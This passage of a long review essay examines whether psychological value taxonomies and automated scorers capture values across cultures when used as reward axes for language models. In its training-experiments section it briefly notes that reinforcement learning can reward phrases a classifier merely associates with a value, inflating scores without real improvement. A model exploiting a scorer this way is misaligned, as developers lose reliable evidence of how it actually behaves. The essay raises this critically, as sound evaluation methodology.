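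The Dutch list also had gaps. De Raad and Van Oudenhoven started with 4,659 value-related words and kept 641, but 25 words from Schwartz's survey had no direct synonym among the 641, so they added those 25 by hand.

Studies based on questionnaires or dictionaries can also miss a value because the whole community agrees on it. Factors come from differences between people's ratings. If everyone in a village gives respect for ancestors the top rating, those ratings can't correlate with anything, so no factor will form around them.

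In 2016, De Raad and colleagues went on to look for a single structure behind the Dutch, Austrian and Spanish words. They argued that Schwartz's list gives too much room to security and too little to aesthetics. Schwartz replied in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017) that it was surprising to find security missing from their results, where none of the shared components or their parts was named after it. Concern for security overrides other motives when people feel even moderately threatened, so a list without it is hard to accept as complete. He conceded that his own list has no aesthetic value, only an item about "a world of beauty" that counts towards universalism. But he added that no researcher invited to propose missing values had mentioned aesthetics, and inferred that few people are strongly motivated by it.

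I think he is right about security, but the inference about aesthetics matters less for a reward axis than for a general theory.

A value that motivates few people overall may still be the main concern of the weavers or musicians who want to adjust a particular system.

Dictionaries can reveal local values, but Schwartz's best objection is that researchers looking for a structure shared across languages have to drop the words that lack equivalents, and with them most of what was unique to each country. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* began with 641 Dutch and 496 German words, and the two lists had 168 in common. For five of the fifteen language-specific values in the three-language study, no single shared component captured even half the variation.

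### Letting people name their own values

A Finnish health survey let people type in whatever they valued instead of starting from a theory or a dictionary. According to *Exploring Associations Between the Self-Reported Values, Well-Being, and Health Behaviors*, more than 100,000 respondents entered 779,392 values, using 23,552 different expressions, including typing errors. The researchers kept the 723 terms that occurred at least 50 times and merged synonyms, which left 472. When they tried to sort these under Schwartz's values, many terms had no counterpart among his survey items, so they needed additional categories.

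Part of the mismatch comes from the format. People wrote words such as "friends" and "wife", which name people they love rather than goals that guide their lives, and a psychologist could reasonably classify many of these as benevolence. The cut-off also works against small communities, because it would have removed a value named by 40 members of a minority along with the typing errors.

### A Chinese list sent abroad

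In the 1980s, most cross-cultural research on values took Western questions to other countries. The psychologist Michael Bond started with Chinese values instead. He organised an international network, the Chinese Culture Connection, which surveyed university students in 22 countries on 40 values that Chinese scholars considered basic. The network published its results in 1987.

The researchers averaged the answers within each country, and a factor analysis of these averages produced four factors. They compared these with four dimensions of work-related values that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede had derived from a Western survey in 1980. Three of the Chinese factors correlated highly with three of Hofstede's dimensions. The fourth, which the network called Confucian work dynamism, was unrelated to any of them. It contrasts values such as thrift and persistence with others such as respect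 for tradition and protecting one's face. It correlated 0.70 with countries' economic growth from 1965 onwards.

The three matches support the idea that a short list of values can apply across cultures, because two surveys with very different origins produced similar dimensions. The fourth factor shows that the Western survey had not captured a difference between countries, and Hofstede later added it to his list.

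The factor analysis used more items (40) than countries (22), so its details could easily change with other countries. It also describes countries rather than individuals. Countries where students value thrift may also be countries where students value persistence, even if the thriftier students within each country aren't more persistent. A developer therefore couldn't simply turn Confucian work dynamism into a slider. Its lack of a match among Hofstede's dimensions also doesn't prove a gap in Schwartz's later list, although Schwartz's survey has no item for thrift.

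Fan (2000), in *A classification of Chinese culture*, extended the list of 40 values to 71, which he says Chinese people share wherever they live. The longer list is a useful source of candidates for new axes, but a classification can't show whether people distinguish 71 values when they make judgments.

### What people call immoral

Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked people about conduct instead of value words. They described 39 short cases to people in Bhubaneswar, India, and in Chicago, and asked whether each act was wrong and why. In one case, an eldest son has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. Brahman children in Bhubaneswar ranked this among the most serious offences, while Americans saw little wrong with it.

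Shweder and colleagues later used the reasons people gave to distinguish three ethics. In the ethic of autonomy, an act is wrong because it harms someone or violates their rights. In the ethic of community, it is wrong because a person fails in the duties of a role, such as son or citizen. In the ethic of divinity, it is wrong because it pollutes or degrades something sacred.

Moral foundations theory covers all three, with care and fairness corresponding to autonomy, loyalty and authority to community, and sanctity to divinity. The haircut and the chicken are still hard to score, however. The son has neglected a duty to his father and broken a religious rule of mourning, but he has not disobeyed anyone's order, and the purity items that work best in the MFQ-2 are about chastity. A scorer built from those items could rate his conduct as almost blameless.

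In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues studied how Chinese and Western people use the word "immoral". The first two studies, with 609 and 480 participants, looked at which behaviours people gave as examples. The third, with 443, examined whether the behaviours people called immoral were especially harmful or especially uncivilized. Westerners tied immorality closely to harm, while Chinese participants were more likely to use the word for uncivilized behaviour that was not exceptionally harmful. The researchers relate this to Confucianism, which treats civility as fundamental to moral excellence.

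*Moralization East and West* compares Chinese, Americans and Lithuanians. It starts from the stronger hypothesis that Chinese people do not distinguish moral norms (*daode*) from conventional ones (*wenming*, roughly "civilized"). Western psychologists have often treated that distinction as basic to moral thinking.

The findings of Buchtel and colleagues are about how people use the word "immoral". If a developer translates the word and asks raters in Beijing and Toronto how immoral a reply is, the two groups may be rating partly different things. The findings don't show that Chinese people mind harm less, since they may use other words for grave harm, such as "criminal".

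Schwartz's list covers civility fairly well through its two kinds of conformity, following rules and not upsetting others. Someone who spits on the pavement fails at both. The moral foundations have no equally clear place for civility.

### Filial piety, face, honour and ubuntu

Filial piety, or devotion to one's parents, is among the most important values in the Confucian tradition, where three of the five basic human relationships are within the family. Every major list has a place for it, but the lists disagree about where it belongs. It could fall under authority in the MFQ-2 and family in Curry's theory. In Schwartz's list, it could fall under conformity, where his older survey puts "honouring of parents and elders", or benevolence, which would cover looking after a sick mother. A user of Schwartz's axes who wanted more filial piety would have to raise both weights together.

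Schwartz's refined list has an axis for face, but it covers only one's own public image. In China and elsewhere, people also try to protect the face of others, for example by correcting a colleague in private. That fits better under Schwartz's interpersonal conformity axis, so a single local idea is split across two axes.

Honour overlaps with face but can also guide conduct that nobody sees. A man who returns a lost wallet that nobody saw him find may be acting from honour, even though his public image was not at risk. Honour is still only a candidate for a new moral foundation, so the survey evidence can't yet show whether loyalty, face or any other axis would cover it.

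Ubuntu, an ethic from southern Africa, is often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. It may not need its own axis. Wild and colleagues could barely tell the individualizing and binding foundations apart in Ghana, where Akan ethics contains a similar idea. If caring for a person and belonging to a community are inseparable, the existing axes may cover ubuntu, but the weighted sum may combine them wrongly by letting a lot of loyalty make up for a lack of care. Evidence from African languages would help here. Renner and two colleagues ran a lexical study in Northern Sotho, spoken in South Africa, in which people rated 138 nouns and the analysis again produced five factors.

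Psychologists have amended their lists by separating face from power, humility from tradition, and equality from proportionality. Each change divided a concern that was already listed. One would expect this if the original lists covered the whole domain, but also if psychologists can only split concerns for which they already have some items.

### The case for structural coverage

In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, Schwartz argues that any value a group identifies will have a place on the circle. He says his theory was never meant to produce a complete list of value terms. People in different cultures may divide the circle differently, give its parts different names and even pick out different points on it. On this view, filial piety is a point somewhere around conformity and benevolence, so a system with axes on both sides of it can approximate it without a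 new dimension.

The lexical studies give this some support. Ingwer Borg and two colleagues found the value circle in data from an inventory based on Estonian value words, even though nobody had designed the inventory to produce it. In the three-language study, Schwartz sees six of the seven components found at one stage of the analysis as closely related to power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation.

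More support comes from an older list by the American psychologist Milton Rokeach. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) used a Dutch panel's answers to Rokeach's survey to build reliable measures of eight of Schwartz's ten values, all but tradition and power. Four of the eight measures rest on only one or two items, and the two lists are not independent, because Schwartz drew on Rokeach's when he wrote his own. A designer who had borrowed Rokeach's list would have had poor axes for tradition and power, which is a reason to be cautious about any later list.

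A local value can have a place on the circle even if the circle's dimensions explain little of it, which weakens the defence. Suppose a local value correlates 0.6 with each of the circle's two main dimensions, and that the dimensions are uncorrelated. Together they account for 0.36 + 0.36, or 72 per cent, of the differences between people on that value. If the correlations are 0.3 instead, the value points in the same direction on the circle, but the two dimensions account for only 18 per cent of the differences. Some of the rest is measurement error, and some may be what the community cares about. Schwartz himself suggests that the value space is probably more like a sphere than a circle, in which case two values that look close on a flat map could be some distance apart.

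*Turkish teachers' values with rational and non-rational truth and teacher emotions* added values concerned with truth to Schwartz's and used multidimensional scaling to see where they fell. The researchers expected rational and non-rational truth to lie far apart. If they do, a single "truth" axis would merge two opposed concerns. A map like this is a good way to find out which existing values a new one resembles, but it can't show that the new one is similar enough to leave out.

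Some psychologists doubt that morality has a small set of dimensions. They think it consists of a great many overlapping rules that vary with period, culture and social role, and have no common features. If they are right, adding axes will never make the list complete.

### Does a local value add any prediction?

A better test uses judgements. Researchers measure people on the existing axes and on the local value, then ask them to judge something that matters, such as which of two pieces of advice is better. They fit one model with the existing axes only and a second with the local value added:

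J = a + b₁v₁ + … + bₖvₖ + cL + noise

J is the judgement, v₁ to vₖ are the scores on the existing axes, L is the score on the local value, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The existing axes already capture the local value for this purpose if the second model predicts new respondents' judgements no better than the first, but not if it predicts them clearly better.

The test can wrongly suggest that a value is missing when the existing axes are noisy. Suppose filial piety and tradition are really the same value, each scale has a reliability of 0.6, and the true value correlates 0.5 with the judgement. Tradition alone will explain 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 per cent, of the variation in judgements. Adding the filial piety scale measures the same value a second time, which raises the combined reliability to 0.75 and the share explained to about 19 per cent. Filial piety would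 seem to add four percentage points although it contributes nothing new. Many of the scales in the previous sections are about this unreliable, so researchers need to correct for measurement error before they conclude that a value is missing.

Aavik and Allik ran something like the first half of this test. They found that Schwartz's survey could hardly predict some Estonian factors, so those factors contained something his scores did not, though part of it may have been noise. This result does not show that the extra content changes anyone's judgements.

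The Chinese Culture Connection's result comes closer to the second half. Confucian work dynamism was unrelated to Hofstede's dimensions, so whatever it predicts is mostly new, and its correlation of 0.70 with economic growth means it accounts for about half the variation in growth. With only 22 countries, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.87, and economic growth is not a moral judgement. Atari and colleagues compared how well their two questionnaires predict attitudes, but they had rewritten the items throughout, so they could not isolate what one added value contributes. The Turkish researchers related values to teachers' emotions through simple correlations, which can't separate the contribution of truth from that of neighbouring values.

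All these studies compare people or countries, whereas a developer needs to compare responses. *What values should an agent align with?* comes closer to this because it compares value labels on texts. Annotators labelled the same opinions about Covid and energy policy twice, once with Schwartz's values and once with values identified for that topic. Almost every Schwartz value overlapped with at least one topic-specific value, but the overlap was generally low. It was negligible for conformity and achievement in the Covid opinions, and for tradition and stimulation in the energy opinions. Labels on a text can therefore differ considerably even when the values behind them are related, though low overlap alone doesn't show that either set predicts people's preferences better.

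A developer could run the full test on a system's replies. Members of a community would read pairs of replies, for example about caring for ageing parents, and choose the one they prefer in each pair. Other members would score each reply for filial piety, and the system's scorers would score it for tradition, conformity, caring and the other values. If the filial piety scores improve predictions of members' choices on new pairs, even after the developer has improved the scorers for the neighbouring values, then filial piety needs its own axis in that system. A negative result would be just as useful, because it would show that the community doesn't need another slider.

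## Tests of scorers: does an automated score measure the value it is named after?

In practice, a reward axis is a scorer, meaning a classifier, reward model or prompted language model that takes a reply and returns a number. The scorer has to be tested separately from the questionnaire behind its value categories. Schwartz and Cieciuch's results come from people's answers about themselves, so they are no evidence about whether a program measures tradition when it scores advice on caring for ageing parents 4 out of 6 for that value.

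### From a definition to a score

*ValueNet* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents a scorer for Schwartz's ten values, and other researchers have since used its labels to check newer scorers. The table shows the steps from definition to score.

| Step | What Qiu and colleagues did | How culture can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Showed workers Schwartz's definition of a value, with three worked examples | The examples suggest whose conduct counts |
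| Texts | Used keywords to pick everyday situations from Social Chemistry, an English-language collection | Situations common elsewhere may be missing |
| Labels | Asked four online workers whether each situation supports the value, opposes it or is unrelated | Workers judge by the customs they know |
| Filtering | Kept a situation only if at least three of the four workers agreed | Situations that communities read differently tend to disappear |
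| Model | Trained language models on the 21,374 labels that remained | The model brings associations from its earlier training text |
| Score | Had the model output a number from −1 to 1 | Users see the number and none of the steps behind it |

Workers first had to pass a test based on 100 situations that two doctoral students had labelled identically. Of 681 experienced workers, 443 passed. A test like this keeps out careless workers, but it can also keep out people whose idea of benevolence differs from the students'. The workers gave the same label 64.9 per cent of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

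The filtering step disproportionately excludes minority readings. Suppose one worker in ten comes from a community that reads a situation the opposite way from everyone else. With four workers drawn at random, the majority's label survives about 95 per cent of the time and the minority's about 0.4 per cent. The filter drops the remaining cases. Qiu and colleagues wanted commonly agreed attitudes, and they say their work covers English-speaking cultures within North America.

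Accuracy also varied between values. Choosing among three labels, one of their models was right only 33 to 41 per cent of the time for power and 60 to 64 per cent for tradition, depending on the version of the data. Newer models would probably do better, but higher accuracy only means closer agreement with these workers' judgements. The trained scorer labelled "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed" as a sign that the speaker values power and conformity, but in a community where small children normally sleep beside their parents, that parent is breaking with custom.

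Scorers can also learn from translated text. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) uses a collection of about 3,000 news articles and political manifestos, labelled with the nineteen refined values. Only about 14 per cent of the sentences in the collection's English release were originally English, and translation software produced the rest from eight other languages. A scorer trained on this release can learn from a wider range of politics, but only through the software's English wording of each local idea.

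### How far people agree on the labels

A scorer can't match everyone's ratings if people disagree. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate Twitter/X posts for the nineteen values. Each person rated 30 posts, and a typical post had six raters. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it strongly expresses concern for everyone's welfare and does not express tradition. They disagreed a lot about humility, because some read the post as a reminder not to judge others too quickly.

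Agreement was low overall, and an off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with people even less than they agreed with each other. The researchers then trained a model that adjusts to each user after a few calibration ratings. The rank correlation between its predictions and a person's own ratings was 66 per cent higher than for other people's ratings, and 28 per cent higher than for the consensus of other raters.

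This success shows that some of the disagreement is stable, because pure carelessness would be unpredictable. The raters all lived in one country, so the assumption that a whole society shares one grounding looks doubtful even without comparing countries. Personal scorers would fix part of the problem, but a community could then no longer simply average its members' weights.

The sample of posts may hide some disagreement. The researchers used a language model to remove posts that most annotators would find hard to understand, which eliminated about 37 per cent of the public posts. These probably included posts full of one community's slang or religious references.

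*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) also reports limited agreement. Twelve annotators chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in 1,000 Russian texts, with two people labelling each text. The two chose the same value 62.4 per cent of the time. In 95 per cent of cases, at least one of them agreed with the label that two language models had jointly selected, but both agreed with it in only 61.1 per cent. Reporting only the 95 per cent figure would make the labels seem far more settled than they are.

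*MoralCLIP* (2025) reports how well raters agreed on the moral foundations in images. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.184 for fairness to 0.417 for care, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.67. The paper links this pattern to research suggesting that ideas of fairness vary more between cultures. A simpler explanation is that a photograph can show someone suffering but rarely shows what each person has earned.

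### Asking for rankings instead of ratings

The usual way to score a text today is to ask a language model for a number. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how stable these numbers are. They took 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, had several language models score them from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it), and compared the results with those of a ranking-based method.

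| Measure | Direct ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models on the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts that some models scored as positive and others as negative | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts scores higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

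The ranking method works like this:

1. For each value, language models compare the 10,000 texts two at a time, and a statistical model turns the results into a position for each text between −10 and 10. These texts become the anchors.
2. To score a new reply, the tool draws five anchors from different parts of the scale. A judge model puts the six texts in order, from most supportive of the value to most opposed.
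3. The tool does this three times with different anchors.
4. It then finds the score for the reply that makes the three orderings most probable, while the anchors' scores stay fixed.

For two texts, the probability that the reply ranks above an anchor is

P = eʳ / (eʳ + eᵃ)

where r is the reply's score and a is the anchor's. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to longer lists by choosing the top text first, then the next from those that remain, and so on. If a reply ranks below anchors at 8 and 4 but above anchors at 1, −2 and −5, its most probable score is about 2.5.

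Rankings help because language models differ more in how strongly a text must express a value to score a "7" than in which of two texts they rate as stronger. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two models that labelled the morals of stories in several languages with Schwartz's values. The models differed less in how they ordered the morals than in how much evidence of a value they required.

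Some of the fall in variance may come from the scaling method, which stretches each value's scores until the most extreme text reaches 10 or −10. This can leave most texts bunched near the middle, where scores can't differ by much. Bunching doesn't explain the fall in sign flips, since scores near zero should change sign more easily. But 29 per cent is still a lot, because for those texts the choice of judge determines whether a user who gives tradition a positive weight sees the text rewarded or penalised.

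A stable score can also be consistently wrong. If the judge models learned from similar text, they may all associate respect with the same manners, and ranking would preserve that shared mistake. Only human judgements can reveal it, and the human labels in the table come from ValueNet, so they are the North American majority views that remained after Qiu and colleagues' filtering. ValueNet was also one of the sources of the anchor texts. Kim and colleagues chose to build the anchors from two-way comparisons because this gave better agreement with ValueNet, which slightly inflates the final agreement.

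They also ran their own study with 25 evaluators, whose countries they do not report. The scores in the database differed from the evaluators' ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for direct ratings by four language models. The method's results matched the evaluators' judgements on 85.3 per cent of pairs, and most mismatches involved texts with similar scores. This is reassuring about the method's precision, but it doesn't show whose understanding of the values the method reproduces.

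Kim and colleagues extended the method to Arabic, Chinese and Korean by having a language model extract value-related passages from web documents, without the human corrections used for English. When they told models to favour or reject benevolence, power or achievement, the scores moved in the intended direction in all three languages. They conclude that steering generalises robustly beyond English. The result shows that the models and the judge treat the values consistently, but no Arabic speakers rated the replies, so we don't know whether an Egyptian reader would call the high-scoring Arabic ones benevolent.

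### Several values at once

Kim and colleagues used the same scorer to test whether language models can express several values at requested strengths. They gave ten models prompts describing a person who values or rejects certain things, either strongly or weakly, and measured how far the answers moved from the models' default answers.

The effects of prompting for two similar values roughly added up. When the values were opposed, models that followed the prompt on one tended to follow it less on the other. For instance, when the prompt strongly rejected both conformity and hedonism, the two scores did not fall equally.

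When the prompt made requests about five values, the one it favoured most strongly dominated the answer. If the prompt strongly favoured universalism and strongly rejected benevolence, benevolence tended to be near neutral. If universalism was the strongest request, conformity could fall even when the prompt mildly favoured conformity.

These patterns fit the value circle, on which universalism and benevolence are neighbours. They also suggest that a user who sets five sliders may get an answer shaped mainly by one of them. But the scores alone can't show whether the cause lies in the answers or in the scorer. Answers steered towards universalism may really have become more benevolent, or the judge may credit any kind answer with both values, so that the two axes partly count the same thing twice. The same doubt applies to conformity, whose score hardly moved in either direction when the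 models steered it alone. Having people score the same answers on each value would help separate these explanations.

### The Inglehart–Welzel axes

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its axes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who used the World Values Survey to place societies on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, national pride and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less importance. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress quality of life, political participation, tolerance of homosexuality and trust in other people.

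Ten survey questions determine a position on the map. According to Ghate and colleagues, the two dimensions explain 70 to 75 per cent of the variance between countries. The dimensions may describe individuals or single replies less well. Each dimension treats its two ends as opposites, so a devout user who supports legal abortion lands in the middle, with people who have no strong views on either subject.

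EVALUESTEER tests whether a reward model, which supplies the reward in training, can pick the reply a particular user would prefer. The researchers matched 24 survey statements with questions people had asked chatbots, and had GPT-4o write two replies taking different sides. They then rewrote the replies in different styles. Combining 18 sets of values from real survey respondents with 16 sets of style preferences gave 288 user profiles. The researchers tested each profile on 24 conversations, with four kinds of style and six ways of pairing the replies. This makes 165,888 comparisons, but they are based on only 24 questions.

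With no information about the user, the model that later did best chose correctly 42 per cent of the time. With the full profile, which included about 200 statements about values, no model reached 75 per cent. With only the relevant facts, accuracy rose above 99 per cent, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly from those facts. The gap still shows that models can apply a stated preference yet fail to find it in a long profile. This is a reason for developers to give a scorer one clearly defined value at a time.

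Without a profile, all six models favoured secular replies, which gave less importance to God, national pride and authority. They also leaned moderately towards self-expression. They differed more from one another on abortion, homosexuality and trust. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, so the models may have favoured the secular ones partly because they were written more persuasively.

A leaning like this could act as a weight that no user has set. Suppose a benevolence scorer takes 0.1 off any reply that mentions prayer. If a user gives benevolence a weight of 0.6, every such reply loses 0.06, even if she is religious and has turned up a separate tradition slider. EVALUESTEER gives developers a reason to check for this, but it doesn't prove that benevolence scorers do it, because it measured choices between whole replies rather than scores on named values.

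Style can also affect the scores. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the models favoured style by about 33 per cent on average. Most also preferred longer replies when they had no profile. A developer should therefore test whether making a reply longer or more confident changes its score for, say, self-direction.

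### Moral foundations inside language models

Another way to test a scorer is to look inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five classic foundations in the activations of 14 models. For each foundation they computed

direction = average activation for its violations − average activation for the contrast cases

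The violations came from short scenarios, each written to illustrate one foundation, and the contrast cases were violations of other foundations or of ordinary social norms. Measuring a text's activations along each direction gives five scores.

Yu and colleagues checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had already labelled. The check was needed because, with thousands of numbers for each text, it is easy to find a direction that separates two small sets of examples. They report that the foundations formed highly separable directions that matched the human labels. The directions were present before the models were trained as assistants, and that training changed them selectively. Adding a direction to a model's activations while it was answering shifted its moral judgements as expected, so the directions affect what the model does.

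This is useful for building a scorer, because a model that confused loyalty with purity could hardly score them separately. But separability in a model is not evidence that the foundations are valid across cultures, because what each direction represents depends on the examples used to build it. One of the sanctity scenarios in the original set involves a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. The Brahman children in Shweder's study condemned a son for eating chicken the day after his father's death. A direction built from scenarios like the first may not respond to the second.

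The human labels have a similar limit. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) reports that undergraduate research assistants trained for two months to become experts in the theory. The project then chose five of the original 27, partly for their agreement with one another, to finish the work. If the model agrees with their labels, this shows that the model and the annotators have learned the theory's categories, but not that someone who has never heard of the theory would divide the posts in the same way.

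Yu and colleagues also tested for the split between individualizing and binding foundations. Atari and colleagues didn't find this split in most of the countries they studied, so finding it in a model wouldn't show that it is universal. A model trained mostly on English text could have learned an American pattern, and Yu and colleagues warn that such training can skew a model towards WEIRD values.

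Models also differ from people in how severely they rate violations of each moral foundation. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 moral violations from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong) and compared their ratings with those of a representative American sample. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The gap was widest for loyalty. More capable models generally differed more from the human sample.

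Kirgis cautions that he used few questions and a single human sample. He also measured how wrong a model rates an act, whereas a scorer has to identify which value the act violates. A model might rate a girl's ignoring her father's curfew as trivial and still correctly mark the act as low on authority. A prompt such as "rate this reply for authority" may mix the two questions and produce a score that is too mild. Matching the American ratings also wouldn't show that a scorer is valid in other countries, because people in Egypt or Japan may rate the same violations differently.

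### Who supplies the human judgements

The clearest evidence that labels reflect their annotators' culture comes from a study of social acceptability in general, rather than of a particular value. *NLPositionality* (2023) had 612 people judge how socially acceptable people's conduct was in 300 situations from Social Chemistry, the collection from which ValueNet took its texts. The original labels correlated most strongly with the judgments of people from English-speaking countries (0.76), people with a college education (0.74), White people (0.73) and people in their twenties (0.74). ValueNet collected new labels, so these figures don't measure its bias, but they show that when developers treat one group's answers as correct, the labels can match some people's judgments better than others'.

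Other projects have recruited annotators more widely. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) gathered judgements of offensive comments from 4,309 people in eight world regions. *D3CODE* (2024) sorted such annotators into six groups by their answers to the MFQ-2. The group that agreed most with every foundation came mainly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries, while the group that agreed least came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Chinese-speaking world and its neighbours. A habit of agreeing with survey statements could explain part of that difference. Both projects asked whether a comment was offensive, not how strongly it expressed loyalty or purity.

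*MFTCXplain* (2025) labels texts for the moral foundations in several languages, but it used one annotator each for Persian, Italian and English, and two for Portuguese. If purity is more common in the Persian labels, the reason could be Iranian culture, the single annotator's judgment or the posts.

None of these projects had people in several countries score the same texts for the same named value, which is the test a shared axis needs. A developer could run it by translating 200 replies and asking 30 people in each of Ghana, Poland and Japan to rate them for respect. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) suggests a refinement. Its participants annotate values twice, once from their own point of view and once from what they believe their community expects, so that a dissenter's opinion isn't mistaken for a local norm.

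Developers can compare agreement within countries with agreement across them. If two Ghanaians agree no more with each other than a Ghanaian does with a Pole, one scorer may serve both countries. If Poles rank the replies in the same order as Ghanaians but score them all a point lower, the developer can correct for the difference. If the order differs, the two communities need separate scorers, even though both sliders are labelled "respect".

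## Training experiments that use taxonomy categories as rewards

A flawed scorer does limited harm when it only sorts posts, because the posts stay the same. In training, the model changes to produce more of whatever the scorer rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Two early projects, from 2023 and 2024, tried to align language models with values from psychological taxonomies. Their models are now several generations old, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but later projects have reused their data and methods.

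### Five foundations, five models

Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, describe a system they built at IBM around the five classic moral foundations. It has three parts:

1. **Five scorers.** The researchers trained a classifier for each foundation on Social Chemistry, the collection that ValueNet also drew on. Each classifier gives a reply a reward between 0 and 1.
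2. **Five models.** They took Open Assistant, a chat model with 12 billion parameters, and tuned it five times by reinforcement learning, each time with a different classifier as the reward.
3. **An aggregator.** A further model reads the user's question, the five models' answers and a "moral profile", which says how much each foundation counts, and then writes one reply.

They don't argue for these five foundations in particular. Their method takes a list of values as given, and this list came with the data.

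The researchers tested the five models on 5,000 questions not used in training. The table shows the average probability, according to each foundation's classifier, that a reply was in line with that foundation. The last column shows how much of the gap to 100 per cent the training closed.

| Foundation | Before training | After training for that foundation | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
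| Loyalty | 74.38% | 98.20% | 93% |
| Care | 74.70% | 96.74% | 87% |
| Authority | 91.58% | 98.83% | 86% |
| Sanctity | 78.37% | 93.05% | 68% |
| Fairness | 85.20% | 92.40% | 49% |

These gains are large, but they depend on an odd way of labelling the data. Dognin and colleagues sorted the judgements in Social Chemistry into two classes, one negative and the other neutral or positive, and rewarded replies in the second class. A reply that has nothing to do with loyalty will therefore probably score close to 1 for loyalty. This may explain why an untrained model already scored 91.58 per cent for authority. A model could also reach 98 per cent for loyalty by never writing anything disloyal, without ever encouraging loyalty.

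The classifiers that supplied the rewards also graded the results. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score, which can include phrases that a classifier merely associates with caring. The gains on new test questions therefore show that training raised the classifiers' scores, but not whether the replies became more caring. Human readers could have settled this. A scorer trained on other labels would at least have provided a separate check, since Kim and colleagues found that scorers often disagree about whether a text supports a value at all.

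Dognin and colleagues don't say who made the judgements in Social Chemistry. The best available clue is *NLPositionality*'s finding that the judgements lean towards English-speaking countries and the college-educated. The test questions came from another dataset, the Moral Integrity Corpus. According to *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers annotated each reply in that dataset.

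The IBM researchers motivate their system by noting that a response acceptable in one culture may be inappropriate in another. But a moral profile can change only how much loyalty counts, because the system uses the same classifier to identify loyalty for everyone.

### From five answers to one

The aggregator learned from about 91,000 examples, each with a question, a user's moral profile, the five models' answers and a reference answer to imitate. The paper's formulas define the user's reward as a weighted sum, with the profile as the weights, but the finished system never computes that sum. The training procedure doesn't guarantee that a higher number for care in the profile will produce a more caring reply.

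The profiles came from the Moral Integrity Corpus too. Its annotators wrote a "rule of thumb" for each reply, such as "It is good to break up amicably", and labeled the foundations the rule involves. A profile built from these labels probably describes an answer rather than a person, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would serve someone with a stable moral outlook.

For the final comparison, Dognin and colleagues used ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases a reply shares with a reference answer. Their aggregator scored highest, and they conclude that it is the most effective at aligning with human values. Word overlap is a poor measure of that, because "You should always obey your parents" and "You should never obey your parents" share five of their six words but are at opposite ends of an authority axis. The aggregator had also trained on reference answers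 from the same dataset, while its rivals were not tuned on that data and saw at most a few examples in their prompts, so it had more chance to learn the dataset's phrasing, whatever it learned about values.

It's hard to tell whether the five moral models contributed anything. One competing system, a Llama 2 model given their answers as examples to combine, scored lowest of all, below the same model given ordinary examples from the dataset. The reported comparison also lacks the obvious control, an aggregator trained in the same way without the five answers.

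### What happens to the values nobody rewarded

Dognin and colleagues trained five models, each for a different moral foundation, and had a classifier for each foundation. They reported how each model scored on its own foundation but not on the other four. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model trained for authority became less caring, for example by advising people to put up with a cruel boss.

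This worry is plausible. In *MAP*, Wang, Le and colleagues (2025) trained models on values they had picked themselves and reported the side effects. The table gives some of their results for OPT-1.3B, a small language model. Higher is better in every column, but each column has its own units.

| Training target | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
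| Helpfulness only | 2.02 | −0.66 | −0.58 | 0.41 |
| Harmlessness only | 2.05 | −2.02 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Humour only | 2.08 | −2.49 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| All three | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Training the model for either helpfulness or harmlessness made it worse at the other. Training for humour made it only slightly funnier and much less coherent. Helpfulness fell even when the researchers set targets to raise all three values. When they instead used the same targets to choose among several candidate replies from the model without fine-tuning, all three values rose, so the damage came from the fine-tuning rather than from a conflict between the values. The researchers used the same scorers to set the rewards and grade the results, so the drops are more convincing than the rises, because the model wasn't being trained to lower those scores.

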